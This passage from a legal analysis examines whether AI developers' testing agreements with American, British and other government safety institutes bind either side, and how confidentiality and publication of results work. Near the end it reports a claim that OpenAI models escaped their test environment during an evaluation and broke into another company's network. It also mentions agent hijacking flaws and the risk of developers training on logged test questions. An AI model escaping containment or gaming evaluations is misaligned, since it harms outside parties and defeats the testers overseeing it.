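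The ARIA agreement requires the parties to bring all actions in the federal district courts. But parties cannot give a court jurisdiction by agreeing to it, so a company with a large claim would probably still have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, contrary to the clause. The government might then cite the clause as evidence that neither party intended the agreement to allow large damages.

### The Air Force and the bomb conveyor

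The *Spectrum* case shows what happens when an agency breaks a CRADA. The Air Force assembled bombs at airfields on a kind of assembly line. By the late 1990s its guided bombs had become so heavy that the line could sometimes handle only one at a time. Spectrum, a small Florida company, spent its own money on a solution. Its most important finding was that the existing lifting frame, rated for 4,000 pounds, could carry 6,000 with modest changes, so the Air Force did not need a completely new design.

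Spectrum and the Air Force signed a CRADA in October 2000 to refine and test the improvements. Spectrum had insisted on protection for its secrets. The Air Force agreed to share them only with people who needed them for the joint project and had signed confidentiality agreements. It also agreed to consult Spectrum before disclosing results publicly.

In late 2002 the Air Force decided to hold a competition to build a new conveyor, and put people from the joint project on the team running it. One of these people asked Spectrum for photographs without mentioning that they were for a briefing on the competition. A supervisor told the engineer who was writing the specifications "not to look at anything Spectrum had produced", but the engineer attended briefings on material Spectrum had produced. In April 2003 the Air Force sent a draft containing Spectrum's findings to the company's competitors,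 and one of them won the contract.

Spectrum sued for $3.5 million. The government did not seriously dispute that the CRADA was a contract. It mainly argued that the information was not proprietary, because some drawings had no confidentiality label and some of the information had appeared on Spectrum's website. Allegra rejected both points, since only seven of about 100 pages of drawings lacked a label and the archived web pages dated from after most of the disclosures. More importantly, an appendix to the CRADA had listed Spectrum's main improvements by name, so those did not need a label. He also refused to read the labelling rule in a way that would leave conversations and live demonstrations unprotected.

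He found that the Air Force had repeatedly breached the agreement, and that many of the breaches happened inside the Air Force, before any competitor saw anything. This matters for AI testing because evaluators from several agencies may work on the same model. Sharing a developer's secrets with another agency may be a breach, depending on who the agreement allows to see them.

The government also relied on a clause that made Spectrum responsible for its own costs even if the Air Force breached the agreement. Allegra held that the clause barred Spectrum from recovering its development costs, but not other kinds of damages.

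### Putting a price on a lost secret

The second trial was about money. In Allegra (2011), in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. The United States*, the judge treated the secrets as an asset that the breach had destroyed, and asked what a willing buyer would have paid for them at the start of 2003. The calculation went roughly like this:

1. The Air Force had expected to buy 162 conveyors over eight years. At Spectrum's proposed price of $128,206 each, that came to about $20.8 million in sales.
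2. A profit margin of 15% left about $3.1 million.
3. The judge deducted a charge for the equipment and other capital needed to earn that profit.
4. He then discounted the remainder by 17% a year, because a buyer pays less for profits that are distant and uncertain.

The result was $1,211,754. Spectrum's expert had proposed $1,721,373 and the government's $477,008. Much of the gap came from the government's use of later orders, which had fallen to 71 because the winning company struggled to build the machines. Allegra thought a buyer in 2003 could not have known about those problems.

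An AI developer could use the same method if an agency leaked the design of an unreleased product. It would need evidence of the secret's value, and Spectrum was lucky that the Air Force had written its own sales forecast. A developer would find it much harder to put a dollar value on the leak of an embarrassing test result. It also could not count on a court order to prevent a leak, which Allegra thought was presumably unavailable against the government.

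Proving a breach does not guarantee damages. In another CRADA case, *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. USA* (Firestone, 2013), the same court found that the government had broken the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. But the company recovered only its legal costs, because the government showed that it would have lost its money anyway.

Spectrum won because the Air Force had breached specific duties about who could see its information. Their CRADA also required the Air Force to suggest improvements and contribute to the design, but a claim that it had done so half-heartedly would have been far harder to win. NIST's "best efforts" wording is softer than the Air Force's promise, so a developer might lose a claim over an honest mistake by NIST that would have breached Spectrum's agreement. The wording would probably not excuse officials who asked for secrets under false pretences.

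### A real contract with few duties

A contract can be valid without demanding much. Either side can leave the consortium agreement on 30 days' notice, so at any given time each owes the other about a month of reasonable efforts. That is still more than the Forest Service's vehicle supplier had promised. The strict duties mostly cover how a party handles what it has received, so they have little effect on a developer that joins, attends meetings and shares nothing sensitive.

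Suppose a testing agreement used the same terms, and its research plan committed a developer to provide "models suitable for joint research". The developer could offer last year's model and still comply. If the plan named the new flagship model, the developer could give notice of termination on 1 June and release the model on 2 July, after the agreement had ended. The developer might have to make reasonable efforts to provide access in June, but if the model was not ready for testing until July, it would owe the institute nothing. The government would still have to protect any secrets it already had.

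## Are the memoranda of Britain and other governments legally binding?

The parties to Britain's memoranda chose not to make them contracts. The memoranda describe much more ambitious plans than NIST's consortium agreement, which is a contract with modest duties. The memorandum that DSIT and OpenAI published in July 2025 covers justice, defence, education technology and AI security. Its last lines describe it as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements".

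An English court would almost certainly respect the words "not legally binding". The two sides could still have legal obligations to each other if they signed a separate contract or created one by their conduct, or if the government made a promise that public law protects.

### What a disclaimer does in English law

English courts look for much the same things in a contract as American courts do, including an "intention to create legal relations", which means that the parties intended their agreement to be enforceable in court. Judges decide this from what the parties wrote, said and did, so a party can't escape a contract by revealing later that it never intended to be bound.

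In business dealings, judges presume that the parties intended to be legally bound. Anyone who denies this has to prove otherwise, and a vague phrase is rarely enough. In *Edwards v Skyways* (1964), an airline promised a redundant pilot an "ex gratia" payment, then refused to pay, arguing that those words meant the promise was not legally binding. The judge thought they meant only that the airline had not already owed the money, and held the airline to its promise.

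An explicit clause works much better. Rose and Frank, a New York firm, sold carbon-copy tissue paper made by English manufacturers. In 1913 the companies signed a document about their future dealings, which they declared was an honourable pledge, not a "formal or legal agreement", and was outside the jurisdiction of the courts. The manufacturers ended the relationship in 1919 without delivering some orders they had already accepted.

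In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the clause as written. It held that the manufacturers had been free to abandon the 1913 arrangement. But each order they had accepted was an ordinary contract of sale, and they were liable for any they failed to deliver. DSIT's memorandum with OpenAI resembles the 1913 document, and anything specific the two sides agree later could resemble the orders.

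Courts sometimes ignore what a document is called. In *Street v Mountford* (1985), the House of Lords treated a woman as a tenant although she had signed an agreement calling her a licensee, because landlords could otherwise use such wording to avoid the laws that protect tenants. No comparable law protects ministers or AI companies from their own disclaimers. The presumption that business agreements are meant to be legally binding may also be weaker when one party is a government pursuing a policy, which would make a contract even less likely here.

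### The wording without the disclaimer

Even without its disclaimer, the memorandum with OpenAI would contain very little for a court to enforce. In the section on security, OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce risks. This "may include" steps such as expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the UK institute and "exploring safety research collaborations", but the word "may" leaves the parties free not to take them. Similarly, in the section on infrastructure, OpenAI will help to "identify potential routes" to the government's goals, which "may include exploring" a role in AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres.

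English law requires certainty of terms, much as American courts look for definiteness. In *Scammell v Ouston* (1941), the House of Lords refused to enforce an agreement to supply a van "on hire-purchase terms" because such terms varied widely and the parties had never agreed which ones they meant.

An agreement to "explore" a collaboration is also hard to enforce, because it is even looser than an agreement to negotiate one. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords held that a bare agreement to negotiate is unenforceable, partly because each side must be free to walk away from the talks.

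DSIT and OpenAI also describe the whole document as an outline of their "shared intent", and a statement of intent is weaker than a promise. In *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining* (1989), a parent company had told a bank in a letter that its policy was to keep a subsidiary able to pay its debts. The subsidiary collapsed and the parent refused to pay. The Court of Appeal ruled for the parent because it had truthfully described its policy at the time and had not promised to keep it.

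The phrase "will collaborate" would give anyone who wanted to sue their strongest argument. In the Anchorage case, American judges enforced a duty to "coordinate and cooperate", but that duty concerned specific claims by contractors, whereas OpenAI's promise to collaborate on understanding risks is not tied to any particular event. The company might breach it by refusing all contact with the institute for a year, but it is hard to see how anything less would count.

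The government has not done much under the memorandum either. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that, more than seven months after the announcement, the government confirmed DSIT had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum. "Trials" probably refers to the use of AI in public services, since the institute's safety testing has a separate history. If the memorandum were a contract, OpenAI might have asked whether seven months without trials was a breach.

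### The British texts compared

DSIT has used almost the same disclaimer with very different companies. It appears in the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), signed with a Canadian developer of language models, and in the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities*, signed with a company that makes synthetic voices. This suggests that the disclaimer is standard departmental wording rather than a concession negotiated by a frontier developer.

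| Company | Disclaimer | What the text provides on testing | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (February 2025) | "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements" | The parties "will continue their research collaboration" through Anthropic's partnership with the UK institute | None |
| Cohere (June 2025) | Same words | Joint work "may include exploring research collaborations" with the UK institute | None |
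| OpenAI (July 2025) | Same words | Joint work "may include expanding the existing partnership" with the UK institute | None |
| Google DeepMind (December 2025) | Same, except "any existing or future binding agreements"; also creates no financial commitments | The company is to provide "priority technical access to its frontier models" | 36 months after the last signature |

A missing end date would matter in a contract, because a court might have to decide how long the duties lasted and how much notice a party had to give. It matters much less here, since either side can stop cooperating whenever it likes.

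DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind most resembles a contract. The parties are the Secretary of State, "acting on behalf of the Crown", and Google LLC of Mountain View, California. They set a start date and a term, which the other companies' memoranda lack. Drafters this careful would have known how to write an enforceable duty, so the disclaimer is harder to dismiss as thoughtless boilerplate.

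Without the disclaimer, the promise of "priority technical access" would arguably be enforceable. English courts try to give effect to business documents. In *Durham Tees Valley Airport v bmibaby* (2010), an airline had agreed to base two aircraft at an airport and fly them from there for ten years, with no minimum number of flights. When the airline pulled out, the Court of Appeal held that the agreement was certain enough to enforce. A court could reach the same conclusion about Google's promise if the company gave the UK institute no access to any frontier model for three years.

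A dispute about timing would be harder to win, because the clause does not mention access before release. Elsewhere in the memorandum, British scientists are to receive "priority access" to Google DeepMind's latest scientific tools, which seems to mean access before most other users. Google could argue that "priority" means the same for the institute, and that access on launch day would be enough.

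DSIT's memorandum with Anthropic does not promise access. In September 2026 Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model, reportedly without letting the UK institute test it first (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Withholding access would not have breached the memorandum even if it had been a contract.

### Contracts made by conduct

People can make a contract without signing one. In 2005 RTS Flexible Systems began building packaging machinery for the dairy company Müller under a temporary letter of intent, which expired while the companies were still negotiating the full contract. Their draft was not to take effect until both had signed and exchanged copies, which they never did. RTS kept working and Müller kept paying until they had a dispute over the equipment.

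In *RTS Flexible Systems v Molkerei Alois Müller* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the two companies had a contract on the terms they had negotiated, even though they had not signed it. They had agreed on everything essential and then acted as though the contract applied, so they had waived the requirement to sign. The judges warned that courts should not reach this conclusion lightly, and advised businesses to agree first and start work later.

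This reasoning probably does not turn the memoranda into contracts. RTS and Müller had always expected to be bound once they signed, whereas DSIT and the developers signed documents that they had agreed would not bind them. DSIT and the developers would work together under a non-binding plan too, so their later cooperation is poor evidence that they changed their minds.

A contract for a particular test is more plausible. Suppose a developer emails the UK institute to offer three weeks with an unreleased model, on condition that only ten named people use it and that the institute deletes its records afterwards. The institute replies "agreed" and logs in. The terms are clear, each side gets something from the other, and both act on the deal. The government might answer that the memorandum shows the two sides did not generally want their dealings to be legally binding, but its disclaimer covers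 only "this memorandum". A court could well find a contract about secrecy and deletion, though that contract would not oblige the developer to supply its next model.

If the institute broke such a contract, the developer could claim damages. It generally could not get an order forcing the institute to comply, because the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows the court only to declare the parties' rights instead. The Act does not protect developers in this way, so the government could ask a court to order a developer to perform. As in the United States, the government would have more remedies than the developer.

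### "Without prejudice to any binding agreements"

In the memoranda, "without prejudice" means "without affecting". Lawyers also put the phrase on letters offering to settle a dispute, where it usually keeps the letter out of evidence. If OpenAI already has a contract with the UK institute, it cannot use the memorandum's disclaimer to argue that the contract no longer binds it. The words "existing or future" in Google DeepMind's version extend this to contracts that the parties sign later.

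The phrase does not show that any such contract exists, because "any" can include none. DSIT used the same words with Cohere, whose research with the institute was still only a possibility to explore.

Anthropic announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and described the project as building on the February 2025 memorandum. The memorandum has no specification, price or delivery date, so a commercial project like this would need its own agreement.

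The best evidence about testing is what the developers hand over. Isaac and Larter (2025) report in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind has worked with UK AISI on testing its most capable models since November 2023, two years before the published memorandum. The newer research memorandum adds shared access to proprietary models and data. UK AISI has written that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

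UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, lists what the institute needs for a good test, including a version of the model without its safeguards and the ability to train the model further. The institute also wanted to protect its test questions, for example through "non-logging guarantees", which would be promises by developers not to record what testers type. As in the United States, developers would be unlikely to share such material without binding terms on confidentiality or access, so some binding terms probably exist.

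That is still an inference. The institute said its security relied on existing government procedures and "bespoke security measures", and a department can follow internal rules without promising anything to a company. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced new "agreements" with the American and British institutes in May 2026, including work to test its frontier models. The word "agreements" leaves their legal form open, as it does for NIST's agreements of the same month.

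It is not publicly known whether each developer has signed a testing contract with the UK institute, what law would govern such a contract, or whether it promises access before release. When an MP asked whether the institute had received early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to identify the models involved. He refused to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Two months later the government told Parliament that the "full details" of its agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were on GOV.UK, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. Those details cover the three memoranda but not whatever terms govern the testing.

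Ministers' other remarks suggest that any testing contracts do not let the government delay a launch. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the MP Charlie Maynard told Narayan that Britain could not stop the models being released, and Narayan replied, "We cannot stop those models." He had already told the committee that Britain's access came from "capability, not statute", meaning that developers cooperate because the institute is good at testing. He may have been thinking only of statutory powers, but if the government had a contractual right to delay a release, he would have had good reason to mention it.

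A House of Lords debate the month before suggests the same. A peer complained that Anthropic had released its Fable 5 and Mythos models even though the institute had found ways around their safeguards before launch. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that the institute had tested the models and that the government had advised companies on precautions. She did not suggest that Anthropic had broken an agreement.

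### A promise that binds only the government

During the First World War, British officials assured Swedish shipowners that their ship, the *Amphitrite*, could leave port if it arrived with approved cargo. The officials then refused to let it leave. The owners sued for damages and lost in *Amphitrite v The King* (1921). The judge accepted that the government can bind itself by a commercial contract, but held that it cannot give up by contract its freedom to act in matters of state. Lawyers still disagree about how widely that rule applies.

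A company in the same position today could also try a public law claim. The doctrine of legitimate expectation can hold a public body to a clear promise even without a contract. Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, agreed in 1993 to move to a new care facility after her health authority promised she could live there for as long as she chose. The authority later decided to close it. In *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power, because no public interest was strong enough to justify it.

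The promise must be clear, unambiguous and free of any relevant qualification. Most of the memoranda do not meet this standard, because a plan that "may include" something is not a clear promise to do it. The disclaimer makes a claim even harder, because the government could argue that it is a relevant qualification. It does not rule a claim out, though, since the doctrine exists for promises that are not contracts. None of the memoranda includes a promise to test a model by a given date, so a developer whose model was tested late would have no promise to rely on.

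The government makes its clearest promise in the memorandum with Google DeepMind, under which participation "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for public contracts. If officials marked down a Google bid because the partnership had gone badly, Google could cite that sentence, though procurement law would probably give it a stronger claim. A developer could also cite the institute's published account of how it handles sensitive material, because public bodies must normally follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to.

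National security can override even a clear expectation. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government banned trade unions at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, without consulting the staff. The House of Lords accepted that past practice had given the staff a legitimate expectation of consultation, but ruled for the government because ministers had feared that consulting them would provoke disruption at the agency. The government could make a similar argument if it used a developer's test results in an emergency. A developer that won its case would usually get the decision cancelled or reconsidered, but not damages.

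Legitimate expectation would not help the government against a developer. Courts apply it to public bodies and to others carrying out public functions, and a company deciding when to release a product is neither. Private law has a related doctrine, promissory estoppel, which can stop someone from going back on a promise not to insist on their existing rights. In England it generally works only as a defence, so the government could not use it to create a new right to test a model.

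### Australia, Japan and South Korea

The Australian Government's (2026) memorandum with Anthropic is a "statement of intent" and "is not intended to have legal effect". This is slightly broader than the British wording, since a document can have legal effects without being a contract. The parties also ruled out any commitment to future arrangements but left themselves free to make separate ones for specific areas.

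Australian courts rely less on presumptions about intention than English ones, but they would almost certainly reach the same result. They have been wary of finding contracts in statements of government policy, even when those statements carry no disclaimer. In *Australian Woollen Mills v Commonwealth* (1954), a manufacturer bought wool after the government announced a subsidy for such purchases. The High Court held that the announcement was not an offer, so the purchases did not create a contract. Australian courts also refuse to enforce the substance of a promise through legitimate expectation, so a company in Coughlan's position would be worse off in Australia.

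The firmest sentence in the Australian memorandum states that Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations for data centres. According to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), Anthropic says it will take part in joint safety and security evaluations as part of its planned technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute, but the memorandum only allows for these evaluations and does not require them.

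Japan's AI Safety Institute has signed memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic and OpenAI. The official summary of the first, Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), describes an agreement to exchange information and best practices on methods for evaluating AI models. The OpenAI memorandum more tentatively aims to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity, according to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026). Both are agreements to discuss testing, and both could be fulfilled without the institute receiving an unreleased model.

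South Korea's memorandum with Anthropic may go further. According to Digital Today's *Science ministry Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security*, the science ministry said the two sides would assess the safety of models in a Korean-language context and cooperate more closely on safety, including through red-team evaluations of AI agents (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave). Anthropic (2026) described the memorandum's purpose only as advancing AI safety. Digital Today also reports that South Korea's AI Safety Institute has a separate memorandum with OpenAI, under which they will share knowledge about evaluation methods and benchmarks.

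Japanese and South Korean law do not require consideration, so a court in either country could find a contract without an exchange. It would still need to find that the parties meant to be bound, and it would find little to enforce in a promise to share views. Narayan told the committee in July 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-release access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He had an interest in praising his own institute, but if he was right, the Australian, Japanese and South Korean memoranda had not yet secured that access.

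## How are a developer's secrets and the test results protected?

If a NIST official leaked a developer's design notes, prosecutors could charge the official with a crime. The duty of secrecy would come from a statute, so it would apply whether or not the memorandum behind the test was a contract. English law can impose a similar duty on the UK institute without any agreement. Confidentiality may therefore be the most binding part of an arrangement whose other terms have no legal force.

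These duties mainly protect what the developer hands over. They give it much less control over what the institute finds out for itself.

### American law

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential business information learned on the job, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Prosecutions are rare, but a convicted employee faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must also lose their job.

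The Trade Secrets Act also affects requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which exempts confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from a company. Agencies can usually choose to release exempt material, but the Trade Secrets Act generally prohibits them from releasing this kind.

A company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but it can use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a court to block an unlawful release. The Supreme Court held this in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), in which the company wanted to stop the government from releasing workforce reports that Chrysler had filed as a defence contractor. A developer can only seek such an order if it hears about the release in advance, so a promise of notice, like the one in NIST's general research template, is useful.

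If the testing agreement is a CRADA, 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7) also bars the government from disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtains from its partner, with no time limit. The agency "may" protect information that the joint research produces for up to five years, if that information would have counted as confidential had the partner supplied it. A sensitive test result from March 2026 could stay protected until March 2031. The model will probably be obsolete by then, so the time limit matters less than the agency's discretion over whether to protect the result at all.

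Classification, by contrast, protects national security rather than the developer. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it. Lending a model to the institute does not by itself make the model classified, but officials could classify a report on how well the model attacks computer networks. They may not classify information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Leaking national defence information can lead to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act.

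These criminal penalties do not compensate the developer. If the agreement is a contract, the developer can claim damages, as Spectrum did over the bomb conveyor. Otherwise it might sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people claim money for some wrongs by federal employees. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a drug company alleged that the Food and Drug Administration had posted its manufacturing secrets on the agency's website. The government relied on an exception for discretionary decisions, but the federal appeals court in Washington let the claim go ahead because officials have no discretion to disclose trade secrets.

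A developer could also argue that the government had taken its property without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. Monsanto had a potential claim over data it gave the Environmental Protection Agency while a statute guaranteed confidentiality, but not over data it submitted without an express promise. The Court said that the Trade Secrets Act was not such a promise. A written assurance of secrecy might therefore help a developer even in a memorandum that is not a contract, though it would be weaker than Monsanto's statute if both sides had agreed that it was not binding.

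### English law

A claim for breach of confidence does not require a contract. The test that courts still use comes from *Coco v A N Clark (Engineers)* (1969), in which Marco Coco sued a company that had discussed making a moped engine he had designed, then built its own after the talks collapsed. The information must be confidential, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that imposed a duty of confidence, and the recipient must have used or disclosed it without permission. A duty arises if a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have realised that the information was given in confidence.

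Coco did not get his injunction because his evidence was too weak. A frontier developer would have a stronger case, because officials who receive unpublished notes on how a model's safeguards work could hardly claim they thought the notes were for general circulation. The "not legally binding" disclaimer in the British memoranda does not change this. It means that a memorandum creates no duties of its own, but the duty of confidence exists independently of the memorandum.

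A person can also breach the duty by honest mistake. In *Seager v Copydex* (1967), an inventor described a new carpet grip to a company during negotiations that failed. The company later developed a very similar grip, apparently without realising where the idea had come from, and the Court of Appeal still held it liable. A tester who learns of a safeguard from one developer and suggests it to another months later could make the same mistake.

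Public officials also owe this duty. In 2012 a senior tax official gave two journalists an off-the-record briefing that included remarks about a film investor's tax affairs. The Supreme Court held in *R (Ingenious Media) v HMRC* (2016) that this was an unlawful disclosure, even though the official hoped the journalists would not publish what he said.

The duty to keep information confidential normally ends once the information is public, and a court can allow a disclosure if the public interest in it is strong enough. A tester who revealed that a developer was about to release a dangerous model might have a defence, but would be taking a considerable risk.

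The criminal law is narrower. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to civil servants and government contractors who make damaging disclosures about subjects such as defence, intelligence and international relations, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A report on a model's ability to design weapons might qualify, but a developer's training recipe probably would not. The National Security Act 2023, which replaced the older Official Secrets Acts, covers trade secrets, but only when someone takes or discloses them for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

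### One test under these rules

Suppose a developer lends an institute an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, together with 20 pages of technical notes. The institute tests the model for three weeks and writes a report. The table assumes that no special terms apply.

| Item | Who owns it? | Who may see it? | Who may publish it? | What follows a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer | The testers it has admitted | The developer | US: possible prosecution and a claim for money. UK: damages, and an injunction against outside recipients |
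| The technical notes | The developer | Officials who need them for the test | The developer | As for the model |
| The report | US: the government, but without domestic copyright. UK: the Crown | The institute and whoever it shows; only cleared people if classified | The institute, after removing the developer's secrets | As above if it reveals the developer's secrets; prosecution if the leak breaks secrecy laws; otherwise little |

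The harm a leak could do depends on what access the institute has. If it has only a login, the developer can cancel it within minutes. If it has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who copies them can run the model indefinitely, and damages would be poor compensation. A cautious developer would therefore keep the weights on its own servers.

The technical notes are the easiest item to protect because they came from the developer and are the kind of information that the Trade Secrets Act and the law of confidence are meant to cover.

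It is less clear how the law protects the institute's report. Suppose the report includes the sentence "The model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks." The institute produced that number, so FOIA's exemption for information obtained from a company does not clearly apply. The Trade Secrets Act is broader, since it covers what officials learn through an "examination", and the developer could argue that the score concerns its confidential product. NIST would probably reply that its legal mission includes publishing research. In Britain, the developer would have to show that the score revealed information that the developer had supplied in confidence. Before the model's release, the developer could argue that even the model's existence was secret, but its case would be much weaker once customers could run similar tests.

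Conversations between the testers and the model are harder to assign to one side, because the institute wrote the questions and the developer's model produced the answers. The institute also has reason to keep its questions secret. A developer that recorded them could train its next model to do well on the test, which is why the UK institute wanted guarantees against logging. An agreement should specify who keeps these records. Under NIST's ARIA agreement, the agency does.

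### Who else sees the model?

A developer that trusts the institute's staff also has to consider everyone they work with. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce began in November 2024 with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy (including ten national laboratories) and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health.

Companies and universities run nearly all of those laboratories under contract, so most of their workers are not federal employees. The Trade Secrets Act mainly covers federal employees and may not apply to them. Their contracts presumably require secrecy, but a developer would need to check. The Act also does little to stop one agency from passing information to another for official purposes, because lawyers generally read it as banning only disclosure outside the government. A developer that wants to keep its notes within the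 institute needs a term in the agreement that bars the institute from sharing them.

By August 2026, five senators had asked the administration which agencies and officials were responsible for evaluating models. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they also asked how it would protect confidential business information when a company contested a restriction on its model.

Classified testing creates a different problem, since the developer's own engineers may lack the clearance to read the findings. Executive Order 14409, which set up the 2026 framework for voluntary pre-release review, provides for classified tests of models' hacking ability. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, developers would lend models subject to protections for confidentiality, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.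 The director of the National Security Agency decides when sharing the government's assessments with developers is "appropriate", so the order does not guarantee that developers will learn what the tests found.

The American and British institutes also share information with each other. Their governments signed a memorandum on AI testing in April 2024, and the institutes have since tested several models together. The memorandum is between governments and cannot waive a developer's rights, so each institute would normally need the developer's consent before passing the developer's secrets to the other. A developer that agrees to a joint test has presumably consented to this.

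The Official Secrets Act specifically protects confidential information that Britain obtained from another state, and the fact that the information was confidential can be enough to show that disclosing it was damaging. A developer's notes could therefore have more protection under British criminal law if the US institute passed them to Britain than if the developer sent them directly.

Confidential information can leak without a disloyal official. According to the senators' letter, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into another company's network. If a borrowed model did something similar at an institute and took confidential files with it, no official would have disclosed anything in the usual sense. The developer would probably have to argue that the institute's staff had been careless, and the institute might answer that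 the developer had supplied the model that caused the leak.

### The June 2026 halt

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the US institute, then called CAISI, to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details, which came from unnamed sources. Publication was to pause while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction, amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institute was expected to keep testing and to share its findings within the government. A White House spokeswoman did not confirm or deny the instruction, and said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

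Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He supported the National Security Agency's role but asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the institute's reports on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. There appears to have been no public reply.

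The institute was publishing again within weeks, at least about Chinese models. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and six days later it released a joint report with the UK institute on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September. Either officials had lifted the halt for Chinese models or the halt had never covered them.

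The reports may have become narrower. Representative Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained on 13 August that the institute had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. The administration had told the institute in its AI Action Plan to publish such findings "as appropriate". Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to explain by 1 September why the institute had been blocked from publishing its assessments. He does not appear to have received a public answer either.

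The institute had largely stopped reporting on American models well before June. NIST's list shows no separate assessment of one since the institute's joint pre-deployment tests with its British counterpart in late 2024, although the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The same list does include the summer's assessments and new guidance under the name CAISI, including a draft on how to measure the extra help that AI gives someone attempting a task. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November was therefore too broad in saying that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

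The testing agreements probably did not cause the halt. The institute is part of the executive branch, and its superiors can generally decide whether it publishes, unless a statute requires publication. A developer that wanted its results made public would have had no obvious way to make the institute publish them. OpenAI had called for a stronger institute a week before news of the halt broke.

### Publishing results without the secrets

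NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows one way to use confidential results in public. The two institutes compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with closed American models whose safeguards had been disabled. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The report does not name those American models, so readers learn roughly how far ahead they are but not which company's model is most capable at hacking. It is not clear whether the developers asked for the names to be withheld or the institutes chose to withhold them.

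The UK institute is more open about test results. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* names Anthropic's model and describes it as a step up from earlier ones. In a later post, UK AISI reported that Anthropic had supplied a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. The institute also published results for an OpenAI model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 had a 71.4% success rate on the hardest tasks in a set of 95 hacking challenges.

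In the United States, the public depends more on the developers to learn what the tests found. In September 2025 NIST left it to OpenAI and Anthropic to describe the flaws that the two institutes had found in their systems. OpenAI wrote that the US institute had found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that an attacker who combined them could take over the session about half the time. It said it had fixed the problem within one business day. These details are useful, but a company can choose which findings to describe, and it will naturally prefer the ones it has fixed.

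No developer or institute appears to have publicly described a right to veto a government report. Developers probably have some right to see a draft, since NIST's consortium template provides for a 30-day review and a developer would want to check for secrets. Private testers have given developers more control. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. If a government institute has accepted a similar condition, readers of its reports ought to know, because a favourable report is weaker evidence when the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

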